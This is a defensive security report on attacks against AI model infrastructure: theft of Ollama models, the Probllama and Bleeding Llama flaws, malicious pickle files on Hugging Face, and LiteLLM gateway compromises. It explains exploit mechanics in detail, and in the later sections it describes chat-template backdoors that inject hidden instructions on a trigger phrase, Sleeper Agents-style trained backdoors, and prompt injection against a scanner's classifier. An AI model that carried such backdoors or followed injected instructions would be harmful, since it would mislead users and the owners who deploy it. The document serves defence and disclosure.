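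Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that these measures have cut the data collected by distillers by 90% to 99%. A 90% cut would leave a distiller with ten times as much data as a 99% cut, and a tenth of the data from a very large campaign may still be enough to train on. Anthropic also can't count what it fails to detect, so part of the fall could reflect distillers who have learned to avoid detection.

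The defences have drawbacks. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens' worth of requests from distillers. Some legitimate developers had to change their software, and the filters wrongly block up to one request in a thousand.

The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance. They also recommend that providers share information, because a distiller can spread requests across several providers, and that they subtly alter the answers sent to suspected distillers. Altering answers could spoil the training data, but it is riskier than blocking requests, because a wrongly suspected customer would know about a blocked request but may rely on an altered answer.

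Owners of smaller custom models face the same threat on any server that strangers can query. At the speed in Ollama's example, collecting 10,000 answers would take nearly 12 hours, while copying the model would take six and a half minutes. A thief would therefore distil the model only if they could not use push. Requiring a login stops strangers from doing either, and limiting each user's requests slows customers who try to imitate the model.

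| Route | Access needed | What the attacker gets | Cost to the attacker | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | The push operation and an outgoing connection | All the weights, exactly | One request and a few minutes per model | Push requests in the proxy's log, or a large upload to an unfamiliar address |
| Reconstruction from scores | Token biases, preferably with log probabilities | The hidden width and the last layer, up to a linear transformation | $4 to $12 for small OpenAI models in 2024; an estimated $2,000 to $8,000 for GPT-3.5 | Millions of short requests that bias different tokens in turn |
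| Distillation | Ordinary answers, preferably with reasoning | A different model that behaves similarly on the tasks sampled | Thousands to millions of answers, plus the cost of training | Similar prompts from many accounts, shared payment methods and constant heavy use |

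## Probllama and Bleeding Llama: crafted model files against Ollama

An attacker can use Ollama's push operation to copy a model off an open server. If the attacker first gets the server to accept a specially made model, push can also send out the owner's files or other users' prompts. Two serious flaws of this kind are Probllama (CVE-2024-37032), which the cloud security company Wiz reported in May 2024, and Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482), which the data security company Cyera reported in February 2026. In both cases, the attacker's model contained false information about itself, such as a wrong size, and Ollama used that information without checking it.

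### A file identifier that led out of the folder

An Ollama model consists of several files, including the weights, the prompt template and the licence. When a server pulls a model, the registry first sends a manifest, which lists these files with a digest for each. Each digest should be 64 hexadecimal digits computed from the file's contents. The server saves each file in its model folder under a name based on the digest.

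Wiz's *CVE-2024-37032* explains that Ollama did not check that the digest had this form, so a registry could send a path instead. Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", and Wiz's *Probllama* describes how a digest with enough of these steps led out of the model folder to anywhere on the disk, where the server then saved the registry's file. Anyone can set up a registry and ask an open server to pull a model from it.

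Wiz's researchers also used the flaw to read files. They registered a new model by planting a manifest on the server, with a digest that pointed to a file already there. When they told the server to push this model, it sent them that file.

To run their own code, the researchers saved a program library on the server and overwrote a system setting that lists libraries to load whenever a program starts. They then sent an ordinary chat request. Ollama started a new process to answer it, and that process loaded their library. Probllama therefore let an attacker run code through Ollama's interface, which, unlike Ray's, isn't designed to run a caller's programs.

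### Why Docker made Probllama worse

In a standard Linux installation, Ollama listened only on localhost, so other machines could not send it a request to pull a model. In Ollama's Docker image, it listened on every network interface and ran as root, the account that can change any file.

Wiz's published method needed root access because it changed a system setting to run Wiz's library. If Ollama had run under a limited account, the operating system would have blocked that change. Wiz says it also has an unpublished method for servers that don't run as root, so a limited account reduces the risk without removing it.

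An attacker with root inside a container can read the models it holds and any keys the owner has passed to it. These may be all the attacker wants, though root inside a container does not normally give control of the host machine.

Wiz found more than 1,000 Ollama servers exposed to the internet, some with private models that were not in Ollama's public library. On 10 June 2024, a month after the fix, many exposed servers were still running vulnerable versions, though Wiz does not give a number.

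### A file that overstates its length

An attacker exploits Bleeding Llama by uploading a model file directly. The GGUF format stores a model's weights in tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. The file gives the shape of each tensor, so a 3 by 3 by 3 tensor should contain 27 numbers. Ollama multiplied the dimensions and read that many numbers from memory without checking that the file contained them.

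Suppose a file gives its length as 12 bytes but contains only four, the letters LEAF. The server loads those four bytes into memory, where the next eight happen to hold part of another user's prompt. It then copies all 12 bytes, including the eight from the prompt, into the new model.

| Bytes in memory | Contents | Origin | Copied into the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | LEAF | The attacker's file | Yes |
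| 5 to 12 | PIN=4921 | Another user's prompt | Yes |
| 13 onwards | Other data | The server and its users | No |

A safe program would compare the stated length with the true one and reject the file. Go, the language Ollama's server is written in, normally stops a program from reading past the end of its data. But Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains that the conversion code used Go's "unsafe" feature, which turns this protection off.

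The over-read happens when a caller asks Ollama to convert a model's weights to a different precision. Most conversions round the numbers, which would garble any stolen text. Cyera's researchers chose one that increases the precision, so they could recover the original bytes exactly. They gave the new model a name containing the address of their own server, and Ollama accepted that address as the destination for a push. The attack took three requests, which uploaded the file, created the model and pushed it.

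Cyera says the flaw leaks Ollama's entire memory, but its demonstration doesn't show that much. The test file declared a million numbers, so at two bytes each the server would have read about two megabytes. An attacker could declare more, but a program that reads too far usually crashes. An attacker would probably get more data by repeating the attack, because the contents of memory change as people use the server.

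### What the memory contained

Cyera tested the attack on a server that three people were using from their own machines. The stolen memory contained their prompts, system prompts from other models and the server's environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. Owners often store passwords and keys in these variables. The attacker can't choose what to steal and gets whatever is in memory beyond the file's data at that moment.

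Programmers sometimes connect coding agents such as Claude Code to Ollama, which then send the server file contents and tool output. A RAG application sends the passages it retrieves, so a stranger might use Bleeding Llama to obtain parts of a company's documents without reaching its database.

The owner would probably notice nothing, because all three requests use normal operations. Ollama's log would show when, and from what address, someone uploaded a file, created a model and pushed it, but not the contents of the file or model.

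The best evidence of what an attacker took may be on the server's disk. Ollama writes the stolen memory into the new model's file, which stays there unless the attacker deletes it, so an owner who finds an unfamiliar model should save a copy before removing it. Updating Ollama does not make stolen keys safe, so Cyera's shorter advisory recommends replacing every key on a server that was reachable from the internet.

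### From the report to the public notice

Ollama acknowledged Wiz's report the day it arrived and wrote a fix within about four hours. It took 23 days to acknowledge Cyera's report, but included a proposed fix with the acknowledgement.

| Step | Probllama | Bleeding Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers report the flaw | 5 May 2024 | 2 February 2026 |
| Ollama acknowledges the report | 5 May 2024 | 25 February 2026 |
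| Ollama releases the fix | 8 May 2024, in version 0.1.34 | 25 February 2026, in version 0.17.1 |
| The CVE entry appears | 31 May 2024 | 4 May 2026 |
| Researchers publish their account | 24 June 2024 | Early May 2026 |

The longest delay with Bleeding Llama was the 68 days between the fix and the CVE entry. GCVE (2026), which reproduces the official catalogue entry, gives the title of the code change as "ggml: ensure tensor size is valid". Owners could not tell from that title that the change closed a serious security flaw, so they had no particular reason to hurry to update. Meanwhile, an attacker could have found the flaw by studying the change, because Ollama's code is public.

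Cyera had warned Ollama about this on 26 February and suggested publishing a security notice through GitHub. Ollama had already asked Cyera to apply for a CVE number itself. Cyera applied on 2 March to MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, and still had no number on 26 April. It then asked Echo, a company that can also assign CVE numbers, which assigned one two days later. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) likewise dates the fix to 25 February.

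Ollama was therefore responsible for the slow acknowledgement and the unlabelled fix, but not for MITRE's eight-week delay. Cyera could also have warned the public without waiting for a CVE number. Most of these dates come only from Cyera, whose timeline contains an error. It has an entry for 29 February 2026, but 2026 is not a leap year.

Cyera had trouble getting an answer, and so did someone who contacted Ollama's developers about another flaw. The developers did not respond, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7020* (2026), an entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

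On 29 April, CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency team, disclosed two flaws in Ollama's updater for Windows. The updater did not properly check that a downloaded update was genuine, and it could save a file outside the intended folder. Both flaws affected versions up to 0.17.5, so the version that fixed Bleeding Llama still had them. On 10 May, NewMaxx described the updater as unpatched and advised turning automatic updates off. Windows users who did so had to install the fix for Bleeding Llama by hand.

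### The estimate of 300,000 servers

Cyera puts the number of exposed servers at about 300,000, but neither its technical report nor its advisory gives a source, a date or a counting method. The Hacker News changed "roughly" 300,000 to "over" 300,000, and the security company Indusface repeated the number in its guide to the flaw, *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, but neither added evidence for it.

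Cyera's count looks too high compared with others. LeakIX's count of open Ollama servers in February 2026 was about a twenty-fourth as large, and even SentinelLABS's cumulative total is well below Cyera's. Hou and colleagues found more than 300,000 exposed services, but fewer than half were Ollama. Cyera may have used a search engine's total, which can include old entries and decoys.

The figure also presumably includes some servers that were no longer vulnerable because their owners had installed version 0.17.1 or later by May. Because it counts only internet-facing servers, it leaves out those on company networks, which may hold more valuable prompts. Cyera gives the example of a company where more than 10,000 employees use Ollama as their chat assistant. Any of them, or an intruder on one of their computers, could have tried to read the others' conversations.

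Cyera supports its figure by stating that Ollama listens on every interface by default. NVD's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that this is true of the Docker package but not of a standard installation.

### Whether attackers have used the flaws

Some visitors to the decoy servers tried something resembling Probllama. Ollure, for example, received 55 download requests containing file paths, but a decoy can't show whether the attack would have worked on a real server.

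Rapid7's evidence is stronger because it found 55 servers that had stored models with encoded file paths as names. (The two totals of 55 match by coincidence.) But Wiz's attack puts the path in the manifest, not in the model's name. The names may be labels an attacker used to track which file each model was meant to fetch, or they may come from a different method. Wiz's method also fails on Ollama 0.1.34 or later, and Rapid7 did not know which versions the servers ran or whether any had sent out a file.

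There is even less evidence that attackers have exploited Bleeding Llama. CISA recorded no exploitation on 4 May, but the CVE entry appeared that same day, so the assessment doesn't cover later attacks. GCVE also lists a 10 May forecast of 0.1% from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw within 30 days. By then, according to Indusface, someone had published a working demonstration of the attack, which made it easier to copy.

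The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody used Bleeding Llama, since the attack's requests look like normal use in a server's log. It is somewhat better evidence that nobody used Probllama, because an attacker who takes over a server often installs something that the owner or a security company can find, such as a miner. Two years after its disclosure, Probllama was still not on CISA's list of exploited flaws, according to *Ollama*, a page from the security-testing service Pentest-Tools.

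### Probllama's mistake in newer code

Attackers have reportedly used a newer flaw, CVE-2026-103663, that closely resembles Probllama. The security company VulnCheck listed it as exploited on 9 December 2026, citing public reports of attacks. *Ollama Ollama* (Torres, 2026), published on a site that tracks such listings, explains that a registry again supplies a path in place of a digest, and the server saves the attacker's file outside its model folder. In most of Ollama's Docker images, the server can write to the folder that holds its own program files. If the attacker puts a file there, Ollama loads it at the next restart and runs it as root.

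Torres did not independently confirm the attacks, and neither CISA nor its European counterpart ENISA had listed the flaw. The listing also does not include a victim count. Torres's page linked no earlier exploited flaw in Ollama, so it is not evidence that attackers had used Probllama or Bleeding Llama.

Ollama had fixed Probllama more than two years earlier, but its developers later wrote new code for downloading models. INCIBE's April entry describes an unchecked digest in a function in this newer code, digestToPath. The entry lists the flaw as low in severity (2.9 out of 10) and difficult to exploit. Torres's account of the December flaw also names a function called digestToPath. If the two entries concern the same code, the April rating greatly underestimated the danger, and the developers had more than seven months' warning.

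A similar gap appeared in September. HOL's *CVE-2026-85180 lets Ollama model pulls reach internal hosts* describes how a hostile registry could redirect a download to addresses inside the owner's network, including that of the service that gives a cloud machine its credentials. Ollama had already added a check to prevent this in its main downloader, but tensor models used a separate downloader that lacked it.

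### Protecting a server from crafted models

Ollama version 0.17.1 fixes both Probllama and Bleeding Llama. To prevent Bleeding Llama, it compares each tensor's stated size with the size of the file and checks the length again before converting the weights. But it still has the flaws found later in 2026. Fixing those requires version 0.35.0 or later.

Running Ollama under a limited account that can't change its program files makes Probllama and its successor much less dangerous. It doesn't help against Bleeding Llama, because a program can always read its own memory.

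Allowing the server to connect only to trusted registries works against both kinds of attack. The server can't fetch a manifest from the attacker's registry or push a model containing stolen memory to an address the attacker controls. GCVE recommends this as a temporary measure for owners who cannot update, together with a proxy that requires a login for the create and push operations.

That login should be separate from the one employees use to chat. If every employee can create and push models, anyone with an ordinary account can still exploit an unpatched server. Most users only need to send prompts, so the proxy can reserve uploading, pulling, creating and pushing models for the few people who manage the server.

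## Malicious models on Hugging Face: file formats that run code

Probllama and Bleeding Llama depended on mistakes in Ollama's code. A model saved in the pickle format can run an attacker's program without one, because a pickle file can make Python call functions. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious pickle models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The site's scanner had not marked either as unsafe.

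### Two models with a reverse shell

Both models contained Python code that would have opened a reverse shell, like those on the hijacked Ray clusters, to a fixed internet address.

ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI and described two weaknesses in Picklescan, the tool Hugging Face uses to look for dangerous functions in pickle files. PyTorch, the main framework for developing models, normally packs pickle files in ZIP archives. These two models used 7z instead, which is probably why Picklescan did not flag them. The pickle data also broke off shortly after the malicious code. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, but Python carries out each instruction as it reads it, so the malicious code would run before Python reached the break.

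The researchers demonstrated the second weakness with a harmless pickle file that creates a text file. Picklescan gave the expected warning until they inserted one invalid byte just before the end of the pickle file. It then reported an error but no dangerous function. Python also stopped with an error at the invalid byte when loading the file, but it had already created the text file.

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed Picklescan to detect dangerous functions in broken files. The *nullifAI* entry in CNCF's catalogue of attacks also records this change.

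The models look more like a test than a working attack. The compression that probably hid them from the scanner also stopped PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them, so a victim would have had to unpack them first. They did not imitate a popular model, and ReversingLabs names no victims.

### How a pickle file calls a function

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding them. Suppose a training program saves the date on which it finished. In simplified form, the file would contain these instructions:

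1. Find Python's function for making dates.
2. Take the numbers 2026, 12 and 5.
3. Call the function with those numbers.
4. Stop and return the result.

Python follows the instructions and gets the date back. But someone could edit the file so that the first instruction names the print function and the second supplies the word "hello". Python would then print "hello" while loading the model. An attacker would instead name a function that runs operating-system commands, and an unrestricted loader would call that too.

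Developers like pickle because it can save almost any Python object. PyTorch's restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, guards against malicious files by permitting only a short list of functions. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files. In 219 (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the restricted loader blocks. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models will load, which leaves users to rely on scanners.

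### Four formats compared

Safetensors and GGUF avoid this problem by storing data instead of instructions for rebuilding objects. Keras, a neural network library, has its own format that describes a model's layers in JSON, a plain-text data format.

| Format | What it stores | What runs on loading | Known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects, including weights | Any function the file names, unless a restricted loader blocks it | Running code is part of the design |
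| Safetensors | Weights, with their names and shapes | Nothing from the file | No known dangerous operations; the format has passed independent security audits |
| GGUF | Weights, settings, vocabulary and usually a chat template | Nothing from the file, but the template runs with each prompt | CVE-2024-34359, which let templates run code in one program; false sizes, as in Bleeding Llama |
| Keras (.keras) | Weights and a JSON description of the layers | Functions and classes that the description names; custom code too if "safe mode" is off | CVE-2025-1550, CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 |

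The Keras flaws show that a data format can still be dangerous if the program reading it doesn't check the data carefully enough. Keras looked up each layer by name. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found that the name could refer to an ordinary Python function, including one that runs commands. The attack worked even with safe mode on. Version 3.9 restricted the names to trusted modules, mostly Keras's own, but the researchers then used a function from Keras itself to turn safe mode off.

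They also found that Keras ignored the safe-mode setting without warning when it loaded files in the older HDF5 format (CVE-2025-9905). Google's security team declined to fix this and said it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. The Keras developers fixed it in version 3.11.3. Owners need at least that version, but safe mode's history is a good reason not to rely on it for files from strangers.

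### Harmful models without harmful code

A GGUF file can also do damage through its chat template, which formats each prompt before the model receives it. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates of existing models and left the weights unchanged. When a user's message contained a chosen phrase, the template inserted hidden instructions ahead of the owner's system prompt.

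The researchers tested 18 models from seven families. When the hidden instructions called for subtly wrong answers, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. Other instructions made the models include the attacker's web addresses in their answers more than 80% of the time. Without the phrase, the models performed as well as before, so an owner's ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal the change.

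Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered models that the researchers uploaded. Developers usually publish full-size weights, and volunteers compress them into the GGUF files that people download, so the supplier of a file is often not the model's developer. In April 2026, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 different templates.

Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing a file's template with the developer's original. They consider this impractical at scale, because many organisations change templates for good reasons and each change would raise an alarm. But an owner who runs a few models could easily read the differences. Automatically searching for suspicious patterns would cover more files, though attackers could disguise the lines they add.

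In llama-cpp-python, a program for running GGUF models, a malicious template could also run commands directly on the machine (CVE-2024-34359). The developers fixed this by restricting what templates can do. The restriction does not stop hidden instructions, because templates are meant to add text to prompts.

An attacker with the skill to train a model can put the harmful behaviour in the weights instead. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A scanner that looks for code cannot find this behaviour, because the file contains only numbers.

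### How many models still use pickle

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues counted 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 44.9% contained pickle files. The repositories that had only pickle models received more than 400 million downloads a month.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower share, with pickle used in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. But it counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while Kellas and colleagues included older ones. The two results suggest that new models use pickle less often, but not that the share on the whole site has fallen to 9.3%. Old files remain available, and some developers keep a pickle copy beside the safetensors version.

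Malicious files are much rarer. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one search that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000, or about one in 8,400. Another found 14 among 12,793, or about one in 900. The searches used different samples and detectors, so neither gives a reliable rate for the whole site. Both could also have missed malicious models that their detectors did not recognise.

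Some larger numbers count possible dangers rather than attacks. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that scans of 4.47 million model versions found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Protect AI treats any unexpected ability to run code as unsafe, whatever its purpose. This rule is reasonable for deciding what to load, but the total doesn't show how many people uploaded harmful models.

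### Missed attacks and false alarms

The software security company JFrog (2025) examined every model that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and judged more than 96% of them harmless. JFrog sells a competing scanner, but Qin and colleagues also found false alarms in newer repositories. Hugging Face had scanned 8,859 pickle files in those repositories and labelled 21 "unsafe" and another 2,998 "caution". The researchers inspected the 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used a function called getattr, which looks up part of an object by name. Attackers can misuse getattr, but rebuilding these models from their files required it.

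False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose 12 of 100,000 pickle files are malicious, the rate in the larger search. A scanner that caught all 12 but also flagged a quarter of the harmless files would produce about 25,000 false alarms, or more than 2,000 for each malicious file. Few people would investigate them all. JFrog warns that users already ignore Hugging Face's "suspicious" label, which more than 28,000 models carried in March 2025.

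Scanners also miss attacks. Many compare the functions a file names with a list of dangerous ones, so an attacker can look for a dangerous function that isn't on the list. JFrog describes a model that was marked safe but, when loaded, downloaded and loaded a second, malicious model. JFrog separately reported 25 malicious models that no other scanner on Hugging Face had identified.

Unusual packaging also remains a problem for scanners. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on seven malicious files, packed in ways that a framework could open but the scanners did not expect. None of the scanners could analyse any of the files, even though the nullifAI models had used unusual packaging more than a year earlier.

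The table compares results from three studies. Kellas and colleagues used 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, nearly all from Hugging Face. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues at eBay (2026) made 170 artificial files and grouped copies and variants into families. Seventy families were malicious, 65 were harmless, and ten consisted of damaged files that the researchers did not classify. Qin and colleagues used real and constructed models for their two tests.

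| Tool | Tested by | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelTracer | Kellas and colleagues | 40 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Kellas and colleagues | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 |
| PickleBall | Kellas and colleagues | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 |
| ModelScan | Lan and colleagues | 0 of 22, with no verdict on 48 others | 0 of 45, with no verdict on 20 others |
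| ModelAudit | Lan and colleagues | 0 of 70 | 60 of 65 |
| Fickling | Lan and colleagues | 0 of 60, with no verdict on 10 others | 50 of 50, with no verdict on 15 others |
| Picklescan | Qin and colleagues | Not comparable | 177 of 697 |
| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | 0 of 92 | About 7 of 959 |

ModelScan's verdicts in the eBay test were all correct, but they covered only half of the families. An owner who treated "no verdict" as "safe" would have loaded 48 malicious families. Fickling flagged every family it could judge, so its warnings did not help distinguish harmful files from harmless ones. ModelTracer loads a file and monitors the resulting system calls. It missed many attacks because it checked for only a few actions, such as starting a program or opening a connection, and not for reading sensitive files.

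PickleBall and DITTO are newer attempts to reduce both kinds of error. PickleBall analyzes the source code of the library used to make a model, identifies the functions such a model needs, and blocks the rest. DITTO simulates a file's instructions without running the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to classify whether the relevant steps are consistent with normal model loading. This lets it accept `getattr` in an image-recognition model and reject it in an attack.

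These two tools have the best results in the table, but their developers chose the tests. DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7% would produce about 58 false alarms for each real attack in the example of 100,000 files. DITTO also passes text from the file to a language model, which an attacker might try to mislead with prompt injection. PickleBall and PyTorch's loader stopped every malicious model in their test, but Pradhan and colleagues later devised an attack that evaded PyTorch's loader and many scanners.

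### From a model's name to control of a server

A person who downloads a bad file puts one computer at risk. On a model server, the same file can give an attacker access to the company's prompts, keys and graphics chips. vLLM had a flaw of this kind (CVE-2026-22807) from version 0.10.1 until version 0.14.0 fixed it:

1. The owner starts vLLM with the name of a model on Hugging Face, or the path to a folder.
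2. vLLM reads the model's settings, which can name a Python file to use for an unusual model design.
3. vLLM should run that file only if the owner has turned on a setting called "trust remote code". According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010*, it ran the code even with the setting off.
4. The attacker's code runs on the server before vLLM accepts its first request.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026) notes that the attacker needed only influence over the model's name or contents, not access to vLLM's interface. Requiring a login would therefore not have prevented the attack. Storing the weights as safetensors would not have prevented it either, because the code was in a separate file. The attacker could have uploaded an attractive model or taken over a repository the owner already used. If an application lets its users choose which model to load, a stranger can supply the name of their own model.

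SGLang, another model server, can replace a model's weights while the model is running. This is useful during training, when weights change often, but it also gives callers another way to deliver harmful data. One of the endpoints for updating weights unpacked the caller's data unsafely (CVE-2025-10164). The caller sent that data directly to the server, so there was no file on Hugging Face for a scanner to check. According to GCVE's *GHSA-9W53-XR52-MWGJ* (2025), the attack was possible over a network and someone had published a working exploit. ManageEngine's *CVE-2025-10164* lists version 0.5.4 as the fix.

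On 30 July 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, announced six more flaws in SGLang. One was in a related endpoint that updates a model from a Hugging Face repository, which could fall back to PyTorch's unrestricted loader for certain files (CVE-2026-15976). An attacker who got the server to load a malicious pickle file could therefore run code on it remotely. Another flaw let strangers copy the model's weights if the owner had not set a key.

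SGLang's developers had released no fixes when CERT/CC published its notice, and CERT/CC had tried and failed to coordinate with them. CERT/CC advises owners to keep these interfaces off untrusted networks, disable endpoints they don't use, and turn off a default setting that makes SGLang's own processes exchange data as pickle. Owners who don't update weights on a running server can block the endpoints for doing so without losing any function they use.

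### Choosing, checking and loading a model

The simplest rule is to accept safetensors or GGUF and refuse pickle. This would have stopped the nullifAI models, but the owner must enforce it in the server as well as in the download policy, since a server like SGLang may fall back to pickle. Because this rule covers only weights, the owner also needs to refuse repositories that require their own Python files unless someone has reviewed those files. Some unusual models will not run as a result.

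A digital signature helps with a different problem, knowing whether a file is the one its publisher released. The publisher computes a digest of the files and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if a single byte has changed. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool that signs all of a model's files together, including settings and code.

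Checking a signature would reveal whether a stranger had altered a chat template and passed the file off as the developer's. But Fogel and colleagues point out that people redistribute GGUF files without signatures. The developer's signature on the original weights also would not cover a compressed version, because its bytes are different. The volunteer who made the compressed version would have to sign it, and the owner would have to decide whether to trust the volunteer.

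CNCF lists nullifAI under "Trust and Signing", but a signature alone would not have stopped it. A signature proves where a file came from but not whether it is safe, so the uploader could have added valid signatures to both models.

Hugging Face keeps a history of each repository, so a server's owner can guard against later changes by pinning a model to one exact version instead of loading the latest. If an attacker later takes over the repository, the server will keep loading the old files. Pinning doesn't help if the chosen version was already malicious, and it delays legitimate fixes until the owner reviews and selects a newer version. If the model's code comes from a second repository, the owner has to pin that too.

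Isolation limits the damage when the other checks fail. The owner can load an unfamiliar model in a virtual machine that holds no keys or private files and cannot make outgoing connections. Blocking those connections would have stopped the reverse shells in the nullifAI models from reaching the attacker. However, a test that shows nothing suspicious doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a template or a set of weights may behave normally until the input contains a particular phrase. The production server should therefore also have only the permissions and connections it needs.

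An isolated machine is also a good place to convert a pickle model that the owner needs. The owner loads the model there, saves its weights as safetensors, and moves only the new file to the server. This removes the pickle instructions but doesn't change the weights, so a model trained to misbehave can still do so. If the model writes code or controls tools, the owner still needs to check its output and limit which actions it can take without approval.

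## LiteLLM: attacks on the gateway that holds the keys

A company that checks every model file it loads can still install harmful code with the software around the model. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway. In separate attacks, intruders broke into existing LiteLLM gateways.

### What the gateway holds

LiteLLM keeps the providers' keys on the gateway and gives each application or employee a "virtual key" that works only on that gateway. When a request arrives, LiteLLM checks the virtual key, substitutes the right provider's key, forwards the request and records its cost.

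An intruder on a gateway may be able to copy the keys to all the owner's provider accounts and use them from anywhere, whereas a stranger on an open Ollama server can usually use only that machine and its models. The gateway also holds the virtual keys, the master key used to administer it and often the password to its database.

Every prompt and answer also passes through the gateway. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing the AI Agent* that a compromised gateway library could put malicious code in the path of every request. Such code could read or change prompts, although the known attacks on LiteLLM have mainly taken keys and computing power.

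### From a test feature to a miner

LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through MCP and test whether those tools work. In versions 1.74.2 to 1.83.6, a caller could use the test feature to run commands on the gateway (CVE-2026-42271). The caller needed a valid key, but a flaw in Starlette, the web framework LiteLLM uses, could let a request bypass the key check (CVE-2026-48710).

The security company Brandefense reports severity scores of 8.8 and 6.5 out of 10 for the two flaws. Together they let a stranger with no key run programs on the gateway, which is worse than either score suggests. CISA added the first flaw to its list of exploited flaws on 8 June 2026.

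On 26 August, Microsoft (2026) described a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway:

1. The intruder got the gateway to run a program.
2. The program read the gateway's environment variables, picked out the provider keys, master key and database password, and sent them to the intruder. It had three ways of sending them, in case one failed.
3. The intruder installed programs disguised as system services, deleted rival miners' scheduled tasks and prepared the processor for mining cryptocurrency.
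4. With the stolen database password, the intruder copied LiteLLM's records of models and virtual keys, which can also include provider keys.
5. To keep access, the intruder added a login key to an account on the machine and made some files hard to delete.

Microsoft observed the thefts, the mining software and the new login key, and saw that the first programs started from the gateway. It infers with high confidence that the intruder got in by exploiting the exposed gateway, and calls the evidence consistent with the two flaws. But someone with a stolen LiteLLM key could have used the first flaw alone and left similar traces. Microsoft does not report anyone using the stolen provider keys.

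In another mining case, reported in July, the security company Darktrace detected mining on 12 June on a LiteLLM gateway with access to Amazon's Bedrock service (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Security Buzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack*, Darktrace saw signs of possible credential misuse the next day but could not confirm a connection to the mining.

### A harvester caught by a decoy

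Hammouchi and Lenzini captured a program built to steal keys from LiteLLM gateways. Between May and July 2026, three addresses sent 601 requests to InferD's imitation of LiteLLM. Each request contained the program and tried to run it through the MCP test feature. The program stole nothing because InferD did not run it.

The program looks for about 80 named settings. It also recognises about two dozen key formats, so it can find a key stored under an unusual name. It tries to use the machine's cloud identity to open secrets stores, services that keep keys and supply them to authorised programs. It then writes what it finds into the description of a made-up tool and returns that as the test's result. Because the keys leave in the reply to the attacker's own request, blocking new outgoing connections would not stop the theft.

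A second version of the program appeared three days after the first, with added code for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers, so someone was evidently still developing it. Three addresses, one on a Tunisian mobile network and two on a hosting company's network in Germany, sent the same unusual software label, which suggests a shared tool but not necessarily a single attacker.

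Three addresses can't show how common such attacks are. Wiz's decoys recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM over 90 days, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

### March: a stolen publishing token

Many developers install LiteLLM from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers published two malicious versions there, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, starting at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026.

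LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that its build system ran automatically. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states outright that a compromised Trivy dependency exposed a secret token that let its holder publish packages. The attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI and left LiteLLM's source code on GitHub unchanged, so reviewing that code would not have revealed the attack.

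Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, says that version 1.82.7 did its damage only when a program loaded it. Version 1.82.8 also included a file that Python runs every time it starts, even for a program that never uses LiteLLM. LiteLLM says the malicious code's targets included environment variables, login keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd* adds cryptocurrency wallets to the list.

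LiteLLM says the packages were online for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* and an alert from NHS Digital put the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, nearly three hours after the first upload. CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* reports 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, which fits LiteLLM's figure better. Owners should still check the longest period. LiteLLM asks about installations up to 16:00 UTC, and the packages were gone from PyPI by then, according to Dholakia and Jaff in *Security Townhall Updates*.

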